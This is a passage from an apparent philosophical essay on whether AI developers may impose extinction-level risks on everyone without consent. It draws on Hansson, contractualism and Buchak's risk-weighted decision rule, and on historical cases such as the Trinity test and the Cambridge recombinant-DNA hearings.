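This reasoning is sound only if the thirty-fifth model resembles the first. Developers release new models because they can do more, and Häggström thinks safety tests seem to have worked so far mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to strain them. Luck is also a poor justification for past decisions. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a very heavy transport over a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but few people would say this made her decision right.

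### The problem with a veto

Medicine has a well-developed practice of informed consent, in which patients learn what a treatment involves and may refuse it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this practice replaced the older assumption that the doctor knows best, and in research it owes much to the Nuremberg Code, written in response to cruel Nazi experiments. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld 2006) compares medical consent with proposals to make the risks of new technology legitimate through consent.

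If a risk to everyone needed everyone's consent, one refusal would stop the whole project, whereas a patient who refuses an operation stops only her own. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000. A veto for all would therefore amount to a ban on every project that puts everyone at risk, including many that most people want. But as Häggström notes, Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that anything weaker than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

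Häggström thinks the closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect virtually everyone. He cites Wong on consent to geoengineering and Varelius on the prospects for informed consent by groups. Infants could not consent to geoengineering or AI development, and some adults would be hard to inform. A developer that asked the world to approve its next model would also be asking late, with its plan already made, and many people might prefer a slower plan that was not on offer.

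Häggström wants collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says neither condition holds at present, and he does not conclude that developers may go ahead. He thinks such consent would matter even if nobody died, because he expects successful AI to disrupt every part of the labour market.

Collective consent gives each person a say but no veto, so a cautious person like Ben could vote against the risk and still be exposed to it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, explains why a vote can still make a moral difference. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects when they cannot do the same to you, and holds that people may use it only for good ends, in a proper way, and if they have the right to do so. He thinks competence does not give anyone that right. When power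 is used to govern, he thinks the right comes from democratic authorization, which restores some equality because the public can withdraw it. Lazar writes mainly about using computers to govern people, such as by moderating speech or informing bail decisions, but a company that can end other people's lives has power in his sense at least as clearly.

### Have users already agreed?

A defender of AI developers might say that hundreds of millions of people have consented to the risk by using the developers' products. This argument has some force for the ordinary harms of a chatbot. Someone who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes and relies on its tax advice anyway has accepted a risk to her own finances.

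A user's consent to an AI product does not extend to catastrophe. She can accept a risk for herself, but not for her neighbour, who may never have used the product. A patient can avoid an operation by leaving the hospital, but a user who stops using the chatbot is still in danger. And agreeing to use this year's model doesn't mean agreeing that the company should train a far more powerful one next year.

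Users also lack the information that would make their consent count. Lazar compares authorizing someone to act in secret with consenting without knowing what you are consenting to, and doubts that either has much moral effect. He notes that OpenAI would not reveal GPT-4's training data or its number of parameters (the internal numbers a model learns). More openness would help only partly, because developers cannot foresee everything a model will do. Häggström says people keep discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after release.

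The developers' own staff come closest to giving informed consent. A researcher at Anthropic who has read the arguments, puts the risk at 10 percent and stays has probably accepted it for herself, but she cannot accept it for anyone else.

### Hansson's fair system of risks

If asking everyone is impossible, perhaps the right not to be put at risk is weaker than it looks. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, finds it plausible at first glance that a right not to be harmed includes a right not to be put at risk of harm. But an unlimited right of that kind would rule out much of modern life. Hansson gives the example of driving. If everyone could veto the risks that others impose on them, people could stop each other from driving or lighting coal fires.

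One could say the right doesn't apply when the probability of harm is small enough, and regulators often take this approach. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A 10 percent risk is a thousand times higher than one in 10,000. But Hansson doubts that any theory of rights can justify a particular cutoff. Even a one-in-a-million risk is harder to dismiss when it falls on everybody, since Häggström calculates that a model with that chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average.

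Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, and looks for the conditions that override it. Requiring only that the total benefit exceed the total risk would let a factory poison its neighbours whenever its distant customers gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring a greater benefit for each person at risk would forbid a stranger's car journey, which puts me at risk and does nothing for me. But if everyone may drive, each of us bears the risk of the others' driving and gains from being able to drive.

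The exchange can be indirect. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while its customers live near another factory that makes something you do use. So Hansson allows a risk that belongs to a social system of risk-taking from which each person gains. But he notices that such a system could give one class safe lives and another class dangerous jobs, as long as the workers were slightly better off than they would be outside society. He therefore also requires the system to be fair. The rule he ends with, which he calls preliminary, lets people put someone at risk only within a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her.

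The way companies now develop frontier AI fits the rule poorly. Drivers endanger one another, but a few companies endanger eight billion people, most of whom impose no comparable risk on anyone. A defender could answer that AI is part of modern technology, which has already given most people longer lives. But almost any new danger would pass if it were judged as part of a system that broad. The fairer comparison is between modern technology with frontier AI and modern technology without it, or with frontier AI developed more slowly.

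Jones and Bostrom tried to work out whether AI is to each person's advantage, and their results vary with age, wealth and attitude to risk. Under Hansson's rule, a developer has to give reasons why a particular woman, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, should bear this risk, and showing that the gains to humanity outweigh the risks is not enough. Those reasons are hard to find if she is 20 and healthy, and could get most of the same benefits from a safer system ten years later.

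The fairness condition is also unmet. Extinction would kill everyone, but shareholders and employees would collect far more of the gains than a farmer who owns no shares. Companies and governments could correct some of this by sharing the profits or guaranteeing cheap access to new medicines. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that compensation is a familiar part of justifying risks. It usually goes to victims after the harm, but for extinction it would have to come in advance.

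### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a related approach called contractualism. On this theory, an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject every set of principles that allowed it. Each person may object only on the basis of what happens to her. Scanlon imagines a worker who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Their annoyance does not outweigh his agony, because contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's and do not add complaints together.

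Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Some judge a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen (the *ex ante* version), and others by how people's lives turn out (the *ex post* version). *Ex ante and ex post contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) illustrates the difference with a case from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second protects each child fully unless it fails, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance that it fails and she dies. The *ex ante* version favours the second vaccine, because a tiny chance of death is a better prospect for each child than certain paralysis of a leg. The *ex post* version favours the first, because about 1,000 children would die with the second, and each would have a stronger complaint than any child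 with a paralysed leg.

Most people would choose the riskier vaccine, but the prospects version has problems too. Suikkanen considers a rule that picks a tiny minority at random for dangerous medical experiments against their will. If the research helped everyone else enough, the rule could improve each person's prospects in advance, so the prospects version would seem to allow it. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the two versions as a dilemma, because judging by outcomes makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify, while judging by prospects may turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

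The two versions can also disagree about a risk that everyone shares. Suppose an AI release has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person two more years of life. Someone with 40 years left can expect 0.99 × 42 = 41.58 years if the release goes ahead, so on the prospects version she has no complaint. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) describes the outcomes version, on which improbability does not reduce a complaint. If a person faces a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded, her complaint is that she will die, not that she has a one-in-six chance of dying. On this version, the release would be wrong, because the person with 40 years left could object that it costs her 40 years, and nobody could claim to lose more than two years without it.

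The outcomes version ignores the odds, so it would forbid the release even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, which seems far too strict. Ignoring the odds can also make the test reckless. If the release gave people Bostrom's 1,400 years of life instead of two extra years, each person would lose 1,360 years if it were stopped and only 40 in a catastrophe. If years of life were all that counted, the outcomes version would then favour release even at a 99 percent risk of extinction.

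*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) proposes that defenders of the outcomes version consider whoever would turn out worst off, and reduce that person's complaint according to the chance that nobody is harmed. If 40 million people each face an independent one-in-40-million risk of death, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them dies, so the worst-off person's complaint counts for 63 percent of a death. In a 1 percent risk of extinction, the worst-off person dies only if everyone does, so her complaint counts for 1 percent of a death. Strangely, the first risk, which kills one person on average, is then harder to justify than the second, which kills 80 million on average. This happens because the rule that protects the worker in the transmitter room, that complaints do not add up, also keeps the number of people extinction would kill from counting.

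The same rule can favour an earlier release. Suppose the developer could reduce the 1 percent risk to 0.1 percent by waiting two years. For someone with 40 years left, waiting raises her life expectancy from 41.58 years to 41.96, a gain of about four and a half months. A patient with one year left would die before the delayed release. If the release went ahead now, she could expect 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 years, so waiting would shorten her life expectancy by almost two years. Her complaint is stronger than any other single person's, and on the prospects version it would prevail over billions of smaller ones. A contractualist might reply that the others' objection to being endangered should weigh more than her request for rescue, but that would be a substantial addition to the test.

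People also value the same prospects differently. Hansson objects to contract theories on this ground, saying that nobody has found a rule for decisions about risk that everyone can be expected to accept. Anna, who decides by the average, would welcome the original release, with its 1 percent risk and two extra years. Ben treated a 5 percent risk in surgery as if it were 25 percent. If he also multiplied this risk by five, he would refuse the release, because he would value it at 0.95 × 42 = 39.9 years, slightly less than the 40 he has without it. If his refusal is reasonable, the most cautious people nearly have a veto. If it is not, the contractualist has to explain why Ben must accept a risk judged by Anna's standard.

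## Buchak's rule for taking risks on behalf of others

Anna and Ben agree about the odds of their operation and what they would gain from it, yet Anna accepts it and Ben declines. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Lara Buchak (2017) argues that people who differ in this way can both be rational. She also proposes a rule for choosing on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk are unknown. The rule gives cautious people considerable protection but no veto, so it offers contractualists a way to deal with Ben's refusal.

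### A weight in place of the probability

On the standard theory, a rational person maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Buchak thinks this leaves out how people differ in how much they care about the worse possibilities compared with the better ones. Some want above all to make sure their lives don't go badly, while others want a chance of a life that goes extremely well. She sees no argument that either aim is better.

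She represents this attitude with a risk function, r, which turns a probability into a weight. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the formula is:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here u is the value of an outcome to the person. Buchak calls the result risk-weighted expected utility, which equals expected utility if r(p) = p. If there are more than two outcomes, each improvement over the next-worst outcome is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never decrease as p increases.

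Suppose a catastrophe has a utility of 0, the present course 0.85 and successful advanced AI 1, and building AI has a 90 percent chance of success. Building has an expected utility of 0.90, so someone who maximizes expected utility builds. Someone who squares the probability of success values building at 0.81, so she doesn't. She agrees that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, but gives catastrophe 19 percent of the weight in her decision. The first person would accept up to a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The second would accept only about 8 percent, because the probability of success must be about 0.92 for its square to reach 0.85.

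Jones's risk-aversion parameter, γ, makes extra wealth worth less the richer people are. Buchak's function changes only how much weight the better outcomes get, not how valuable any outcome is.

### The most cautious reasonable attitude

Buchak imagines that an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and that a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would ease a pulled muscle slightly. She thinks you could reasonably choose either for yourself but should choose ice for him, since you don't know whether he would take the gamble. If you chose heat, he could criticize you even if it worked. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, though, you should choose heat for him too.

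She draws what she calls the Risk Principle from such cases. Under this principle, when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you know, you should use his attitude. When you don't know it, you should assume that he has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

Her argument rests on how you could justify your choice to him afterwards. If you chose heat and he ends up in intense pain, "it might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse. If you chose ice and it did nothing for a spasm, "it might have been a pulled muscle" is a fair answer. People who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification, so you should give bad outcomes extra weight. People who end up fairly well off are still owed some justification if they could have done better, so you shouldn't consider only the worst case.

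Buchak thinks that most people's willingness to take a risk doesn't justify taking it for someone else if a sizeable minority would refuse it. Ice-cream flavours are different. If you are buying for a friend and don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla, it is enough that most people like chocolate.

Buchak thinks a person who never drives because she might crash may be consistent but is unreasonable, because she ignores everything she is missing. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) suggests a limit on reasonable caution, which she calls very speculative. At that limit, a person gives about five times as much weight to the worse half of the possible outcomes as to the better half. Raising the probability to the power of about 2.6 fits this limit, because 0.5 to that power is about one sixth, the share of the weight that goes to the better half. Buchak doesn't specify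 the weights for other probabilities, so other functions would fit too.

| Attitude | Value of building at a 90% chance of success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (square root of p) | 0.95 | 28% |
| Neutral (p) | 0.90 | 15% |
| Cautious (p squared) | 0.81 | 8% |
| Near Buchak's limit (p to the power 2.6) | 0.76 | 6% |

With this last function, a 5 percent chance of dying in surgery counts as about 12 percent. An operation that gives a patient 25 years if it succeeds is therefore worth about 22 years, more than the 20 he would have without it. So a surgeon deciding for an unconscious stranger with Ben's prospects should operate. Ben himself treated the 5 percent chance as 25 percent, well beyond the limit. Buchak leaves open whether a surgeon who knows that a patient has an unreasonable attitude should defer to it.

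The contractualists' hypothetical AI release, which has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds two years of life, would also pass. Even with the most cautious reasonable weighting, the release is worth about 40.9 years to someone with 40 years left.

### Climate policy

Buchak applies her rule to a simplified choice between two climate policies. One leaves emissions unrestricted, with a 5 percent chance of 6 degrees of warming. The other limits emissions and reduces that chance to 1 percent. In units she made up for the example, the warming is worth −10,000 to each future person and −1,000 to each person alive now. If the warming doesn't happen, everyone gets 500 under the first policy and 0 under the second.

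By expected value, unrestricted emissions are better for future people than limits (−25 against −100). If future people raise probabilities to the power 2.5, the values become about −764 and −248, and they prefer the limits. Nobody can ask future people which attitude they have, so Buchak's rule is to assume the cautious one. She thinks their preference must count at least equally, because there will be at least as many of them as there are people now and they have more at stake. In her example this is enough to justify the limits, which make each future person better off by about 516 on the cautious weighting and each living person worse off by 435 in expected value.

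Advanced AI is a harder case than this one. Buchak says her argument doesn't cover a policy that might be wonderful for living people and terrible for future people, when the living are known to be relatively fond of risk.

### A developer who likes to gamble

Suppose the head of a frontier developer has the risk-seeking attitude in the table, so that he would build at any risk up to 28 percent. Buchak's rule lets him take that gamble with his own life, just as Musk said he would board a rocket that might explode. But when other people's lives are at stake, the rule requires him to set his own attitude aside and use the most cautious reasonable weighting. At a 10 percent risk, that weighting gives building a value of 0.76, which is lower than the value of the present course, so he should not build. Growiec and Prettner feared that a leader would impose his own appetite for risk on everyone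 else. A leader who followed Buchak's rule would not do so, though nothing in the rule compels him to follow it.

No survey has yet measured whether the public's attitude to risk is as bold as the developer's, though he might claim to know that it is. Buchak is unsure whether knowing the average attitude of someone's age group or social class would justify using it to decide for that person. She accepts that small groups, such as elected officials, may sometimes decide for large ones, but only if the large group has authorized them or they resemble it in the relevant ways. The public has not authorized a company's board to decide for it, and the board does not resemble the public in those ways.

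The rule still leaves the developer a lot of discretion. It sets how much weight the probabilities get, but he estimates them himself. If he puts the risk at 5 percent, building is worth 0.88 under the most cautious reasonable weighting, and he may go ahead. Buchak also requires that the probabilities be reasonable, but AI researchers' own estimates differ so widely that this excludes little.

The rule also does not count against the marginal-risk defence. If a developer's participation really lowers the chance of catastrophe from 21 to 20 percent, and the outcomes are otherwise the same, every reasonable attitude to risk favours building, since nobody prefers a smaller chance of success. A critic of this defence therefore has to challenge the estimate of what rivals would do.

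### If the present course is risky too

In the worked example, the present course is a sure thing worth 0.85. But humanity faces existential risks even without AI, as Aaronson pointed out, and people die of diseases that AI might cure. Suppose the present course has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and is worth 0.85 otherwise. The highest acceptable risk from building AI then rises from 15 to 19 percent for someone neutral about risk, and from 6 to 11 percent for the most cautious reasonable person.

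Someone who is dying has little to lose by gambling. If a woman has one year left and the gamble would give her either 40 years or immediate death, the most cautious reasonable weighting would let her accept a 76 percent chance of death. Buchak's rule takes into account what people would lose by waiting, which Buchak counts as an advantage over the precautionary principle. In its strong form, that principle requires people to prevent any serious environmental harm they can't rule out, whatever prevention costs.

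The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applies the same point to human extinction. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports his argument that humanity's survival is a gamble, because the future might contain enormous happiness or enormous suffering. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare, and gives the worst futures a great deal of extra weight, may then have to favour voluntary human extinction. Pettigrew doesn't recommend this, but he thinks it casts doubt on setting priorities by combining a theory of value with a theory of risk.

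Mogensen replies that respect for other people's attitudes should start from what each person would accept for herself. Someone who may never exist has no level of welfare in the futures without her, so there is no gamble to evaluate from her point of view. This reply blocks Pettigrew's conclusion, but it also undermines Buchak's argument about climate policy, because the policy people choose affects who will be born. The claims of the eight billion people alive now are unaffected, and they are enough to apply the rule to an AI developer.

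Another objection is that the rule treats harms and missed benefits asymmetrically. If you choose ice for a man who would have gambled on heat, he loses a chance of relief, but under Buchak's rule he has no complaint. She defends this with the example of a car pool. A driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive without fixing the belts, but not to fix them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to leave on time. In 2019 Buchak wrote that she did not know why the asymmetry exists. In the abstract for her Jack Smart Lecture, given at the Australian National University in July 2026, she still says that the principle "lacks justification" as it stands, and offers to justify it by linking choices for one person to the distribution of goods among many.

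Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) had already raised a difficulty for an earlier argument of this kind, which treats a person's possible futures as if they were different people and gives priority to whichever would be worst off. If that is why we should be cautious on someone's behalf, it is unclear why we should stop being cautious when we learn that he likes risk. The paper also reports a review of experiments, which found that people are sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. So the practice that Buchak appeals to may be less settled than her examples suggest.

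### Whether the most timid decide

Buchak's rule lets the most cautious reasonable person set the standard for strangers, which can look like a veto. She has a partial answer, since the rule excludes extreme caution and uses people's own attitudes once they are known. She also declines to endorse the view that a group may take only the risks that every member would accept, because it ignores people who are more willing to take risks.

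Buchak offers her limit as speculation, but notes that it roughly matches an experiment on distributing medical benefits, in which participants counted the interests of the worst-off about five times as much as those of the best-off. Most participants were much less cautious about risks to themselves. A critic could set a different limit, but the choice matters less than it seems because, if the weight is a power of the probability, an exponent of 2.6 lowers the acceptable risk by at most a factor of 2.6. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, between 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the acceptable risk is 97 percent by the average and about 75 percent under the most cautious reasonable weighting. Someone who finds both figures absurd must object to how Bostrom values the outcomes.

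Even if a developer knew everyone's attitudes, it would need a way to combine them. Some philosophers suggest using the average attitude. Pettigrew would average people's risk functions but give more weight to cautious people. Suppose three people have the risk-seeking, neutral and most cautious attitudes in the table. At a 90 percent chance of success, their average value for building is 0.87, so they build. If the cautious person counts double, the average is 0.84, and they don't. All three agree about the odds and the stakes, so the decision depends entirely on how much extra weight the cautious person gets, and no amount is obviously right.

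One person's attitude to risk may have to decide for everyone. In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, Hayashi (2020) assumes, plausibly, that society should become more risk-averse if individuals do, and should prefer one gamble to another if everyone does. He proves that, if each person's ranking of risk-free outcomes is held fixed, society's ranking of gambles must then always match one individual's. That person need not be the most risk-averse, but everyone else's attitude to risk is ignored.

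### Choices that everyone dislikes

Respecting people's different attitudes to risk can also conflict with getting good results. According to *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), Simon Blessenohl argued that we must sometimes choose either an act that everyone likes less than an alternative, or an act that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative.

Suppose a hospital has two treatment plans. In the first, Anna gets a coin flip between ten extra years of life and none, and Ben gets four extra years for certain. In the second, they swap, and each also gets an extra tenth of a year. Anna goes by the average, so she prefers her coin flip, which averages 5 years, to 4.1 years for certain. Ben is cautious and prefers his four certain years to the coin flip. Both therefore want the first plan. But however the coin lands, the second plan gives Anna a tenth of a year more than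 the first gives Ben, and gives Ben a tenth of a year more than the first gives Anna. If it doesn't matter who gets which years, the second plan is sure to turn out better.

Nor is the problem confined to people with different attitudes. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines Cat and Dan, who both give three-quarters of the weight to the worse half of their possible outcomes. A coin decides which of two results each policy has:

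| | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Value to Cat | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 |
| Policy D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 |

Both prefer policy D. Now suppose that society first evaluates each result of the coin toss, giving three-quarters of the weight to whoever is worse off, and then gives three-quarters of the weight to the worse result. Policy C is worth 32 either way. Policy D is worth 29 if the coin lands heads and 39 if it lands tails, so its overall value is 31.5. Society would choose C, even though everyone prefers D, to avoid a risk that no individual faces.

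Nebel considers evaluating each person's gamble first and then combining the results, but this method sometimes recommends a policy that is sure to produce a worse distribution. Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk still requires starting with each person's own gamble. Pettigrew answers that a decision-maker needs to justify only the attitude it adopts, not each choice that follows from it. Mogensen is unconvinced, because someone who chose a plan that both Anna and Ben disliked could hardly claim to have respected them.

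This conflict doesn't arise for a pure extinction risk if everyone would gain equally from success, because everyone then either dies or benefits together. Society faces the same gamble as each member. The conflict returns when the gains differ, as they do between a 20-year-old and a patient with a year to live.

### Judging by the average alone

The main rival to Buchak's rule is to judge risks to other people by expected value, whatever their attitudes to risk. Nebel sets out two arguments for it from the economist John Harsanyi. The first is that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose whatever gave the highest average welfare. The second is a proof that if individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and society never goes against a unanimous preference, society must add up everyone's welfare, giving each person equal weight. Both arguments assume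 that rational people decide by expected utility, which Buchak denies. But judging by expected value has the advantage that, for a fixed population and agreed odds, the expected total welfare always equals the sum of each person's expected welfare. A hospital that judged this way would choose the second plan for Anna and Ben, and would have to tell Ben that he had misjudged which gamble was better for him.

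Policy-makers who take risks for many people often work this way already. Thoma explains that health economists measure how much patients value different states of health and then choose the policy with the highest expected total, without asking how patients feel about risk. She imagines two treatments for a fatal condition. One shortens the patient's life by two years for certain, and the other has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years. A patient can reasonably choose the certain loss. But a health service that treats 1,000 patients can expect the risky treatment to shorten their lives by about 1,800 years in total, compared with exactly 2,000 for the safe one.

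Thoma thinks that whether the health service may do this against its patients' wishes depends on what an attitude to risk is. If people value safety for its own sake, someone who exposes them to a gamble takes away something they care about, even if the gamble turns out well. If their attitude is only a way of pursuing longer or better lives, another way may serve them just as well. She compares the second kind of attitude to a habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which a friend doing your shopping has no reason to copy. Buchak regards risk attitudes as ways of pursuing one's ends, so Thoma thinks the case for deferring to them is less clear on Buchak's own theory.

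The argument from large numbers works because the patients' risks are separate, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Buchak accepts it for repeated gambles. Given a choice between four dollars for certain and a coin flip for ten dollars or nothing, one person may reasonably take the flip and another the four dollars, but nearly everyone should choose the flips over a long series of such choices. Health services and insurers can rely on this argument, but an AI developer can't, because a catastrophe would happen at once to everyone it put at risk, and nobody would be left to benefit if later gambles went well.

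## The Trinity test of 1945 and the Cambridge DNA hearings of 1976

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb decided among themselves whether to take a risk that could have killed everyone. In 1976, biologists at Harvard planned experiments that some of their colleagues thought could cause an epidemic, but the city of Cambridge halted the work and let a group of residents judge it.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

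The Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, was the first nuclear explosion. Some of the scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. A fission bomb heats the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei can collide and fuse, releasing more energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicists Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they continued the project while trying to work out the risk.

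Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the fullest surviving account of the calculation in August 1946, a year after the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog Restricted Data that he has found references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has never seen it. He thinks the physicists' reasoning before the test was probably similar to that in the 1946 paper.

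The 1946 paper compares how fast nitrogen fusion adds energy to hot air with how fast the air loses energy as X-rays. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if, at some temperature, fusion adds energy at least as fast as the X-rays carry it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every close encounter between two nuclei caused a reaction and that all the energy released stayed on the spot to keep the fire going. A graph that Physics Today reproduces from the paper also includes a curve for a more realistic case, in which slow nuclei rarely fuse.

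Even under the exaggerated assumptions, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and the physicists were uneasy about temperatures around 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees). They estimated that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air that much. In a fireball that large, the X-rays would also take extra energy from the electrons they struck as they escaped, which would help put the fire out.

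The paper's last page, written after the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, nonetheless allows for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Later work supported the physicists. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that no bomb could ignite the Earth's air or seas. Wellerstein explains that igniting the oceans would take 20 times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons, roughly a billion times as powerful as the Trinity bomb.

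Three months after the July 1945 test, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater then than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was overstating the old uncertainty to make his new bomb look safe. Fermi is said to have taken bets before the test on whether it would destroy New Mexico or the whole world, which everyone understood as a joke. James Conant, a leader of the wartime bomb effort, watched the test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

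The decision to go ahead seems to have been made inside the project. A reader's comment on Wellerstein's post says Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine* found no evidence that the scientists ever told the civilian authorities about the danger. This claim deserves some caution because it is second-hand and rests on an absence of evidence. In Germany, the same worry apparently reached the head of government. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes an account in which Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a glowing star, though Germany mostly gave up on a bomb for practical reasons.

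Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity. The war with Japan went on, but the fear that had persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer to press ahead no longer applied.

### Compton's three in a million

People who write about extinction risk often cite Compton as a decision-maker who set a risk limit in advance. The source is an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for *The American Weekly* in 1959. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the passage. Compton told her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly less.

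The figure varies between accounts. A note to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, an interview with the physicist Hans Bethe, gives it as "slightly less" than one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 paper contains no probability and no result from which to derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so there was nothing to assign a probability to.

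Kent still thinks Compton gave the limit of three in a million, because Buck's article made him look like someone who had gambled with humanity and, as far as Kent knows, he never corrected it. That inference is reasonable, but it shows only what Compton said 14 years after the test. A leaflet by the peace group Salisbury CND (2025) quotes a version without a number from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, in which Compton wanted a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. This is stricter than a limit of three in a million. It is also odd that the calculated risk was just under the limit, so the story may have been embellished.

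There is fair evidence that Compton named a limit on acceptable risk, but little evidence that he used it when it mattered, and none that anyone calculated a risk to compare with it.

If he did mean it, the limit was less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. But he set it for a war against Hitler. The risk Musk accepts for AI, 10 percent or more, is at least 33,000 times as high.

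### The biologists' own rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. The result, recombinant DNA, could be copied inside bacteria. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the alarm to a plan by Paul Berg at Stanford to work with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object, partly because he worried that the genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack later described the situation as "pre-Hiroshima".

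Berg took the criticism seriously. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume them.

This was an unusual act of restraint, and hardly anyone outside the field could have spotted the danger. But Berg and other molecular biologists organised the meeting, and its declared purposes were to review scientific progress and discuss how to deal with possible hazards. They did not include asking whether society wanted the research or who should decide that. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist whose recollection Fredrickson quotes, wrote that some basic questions were "not confronted at all". He also pointed out that nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them and so taking some risk. Testing a new AI system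 raises a similar problem.

Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, that people took the pause as an admission of guilt, reasoning that the scientists would not have stopped if the work were safe.

### The citizens of Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned to rebuild a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. P3 requires controlled access and air pressure that keeps microbes from drifting out. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a local weekly ran the story on its cover, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing.

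Vellucci was not impartial. He disliked Harvard so much that he once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. At the hearing on 23 June, he warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Protesters' signs read "No Recombination Without Representation". Councillors asked whether there was zero risk, and the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received. A residents' committee wrote to the local paper that a nuclear accident would at least be "swift and merciful", while a disaster caused by the DNA research might be slow.

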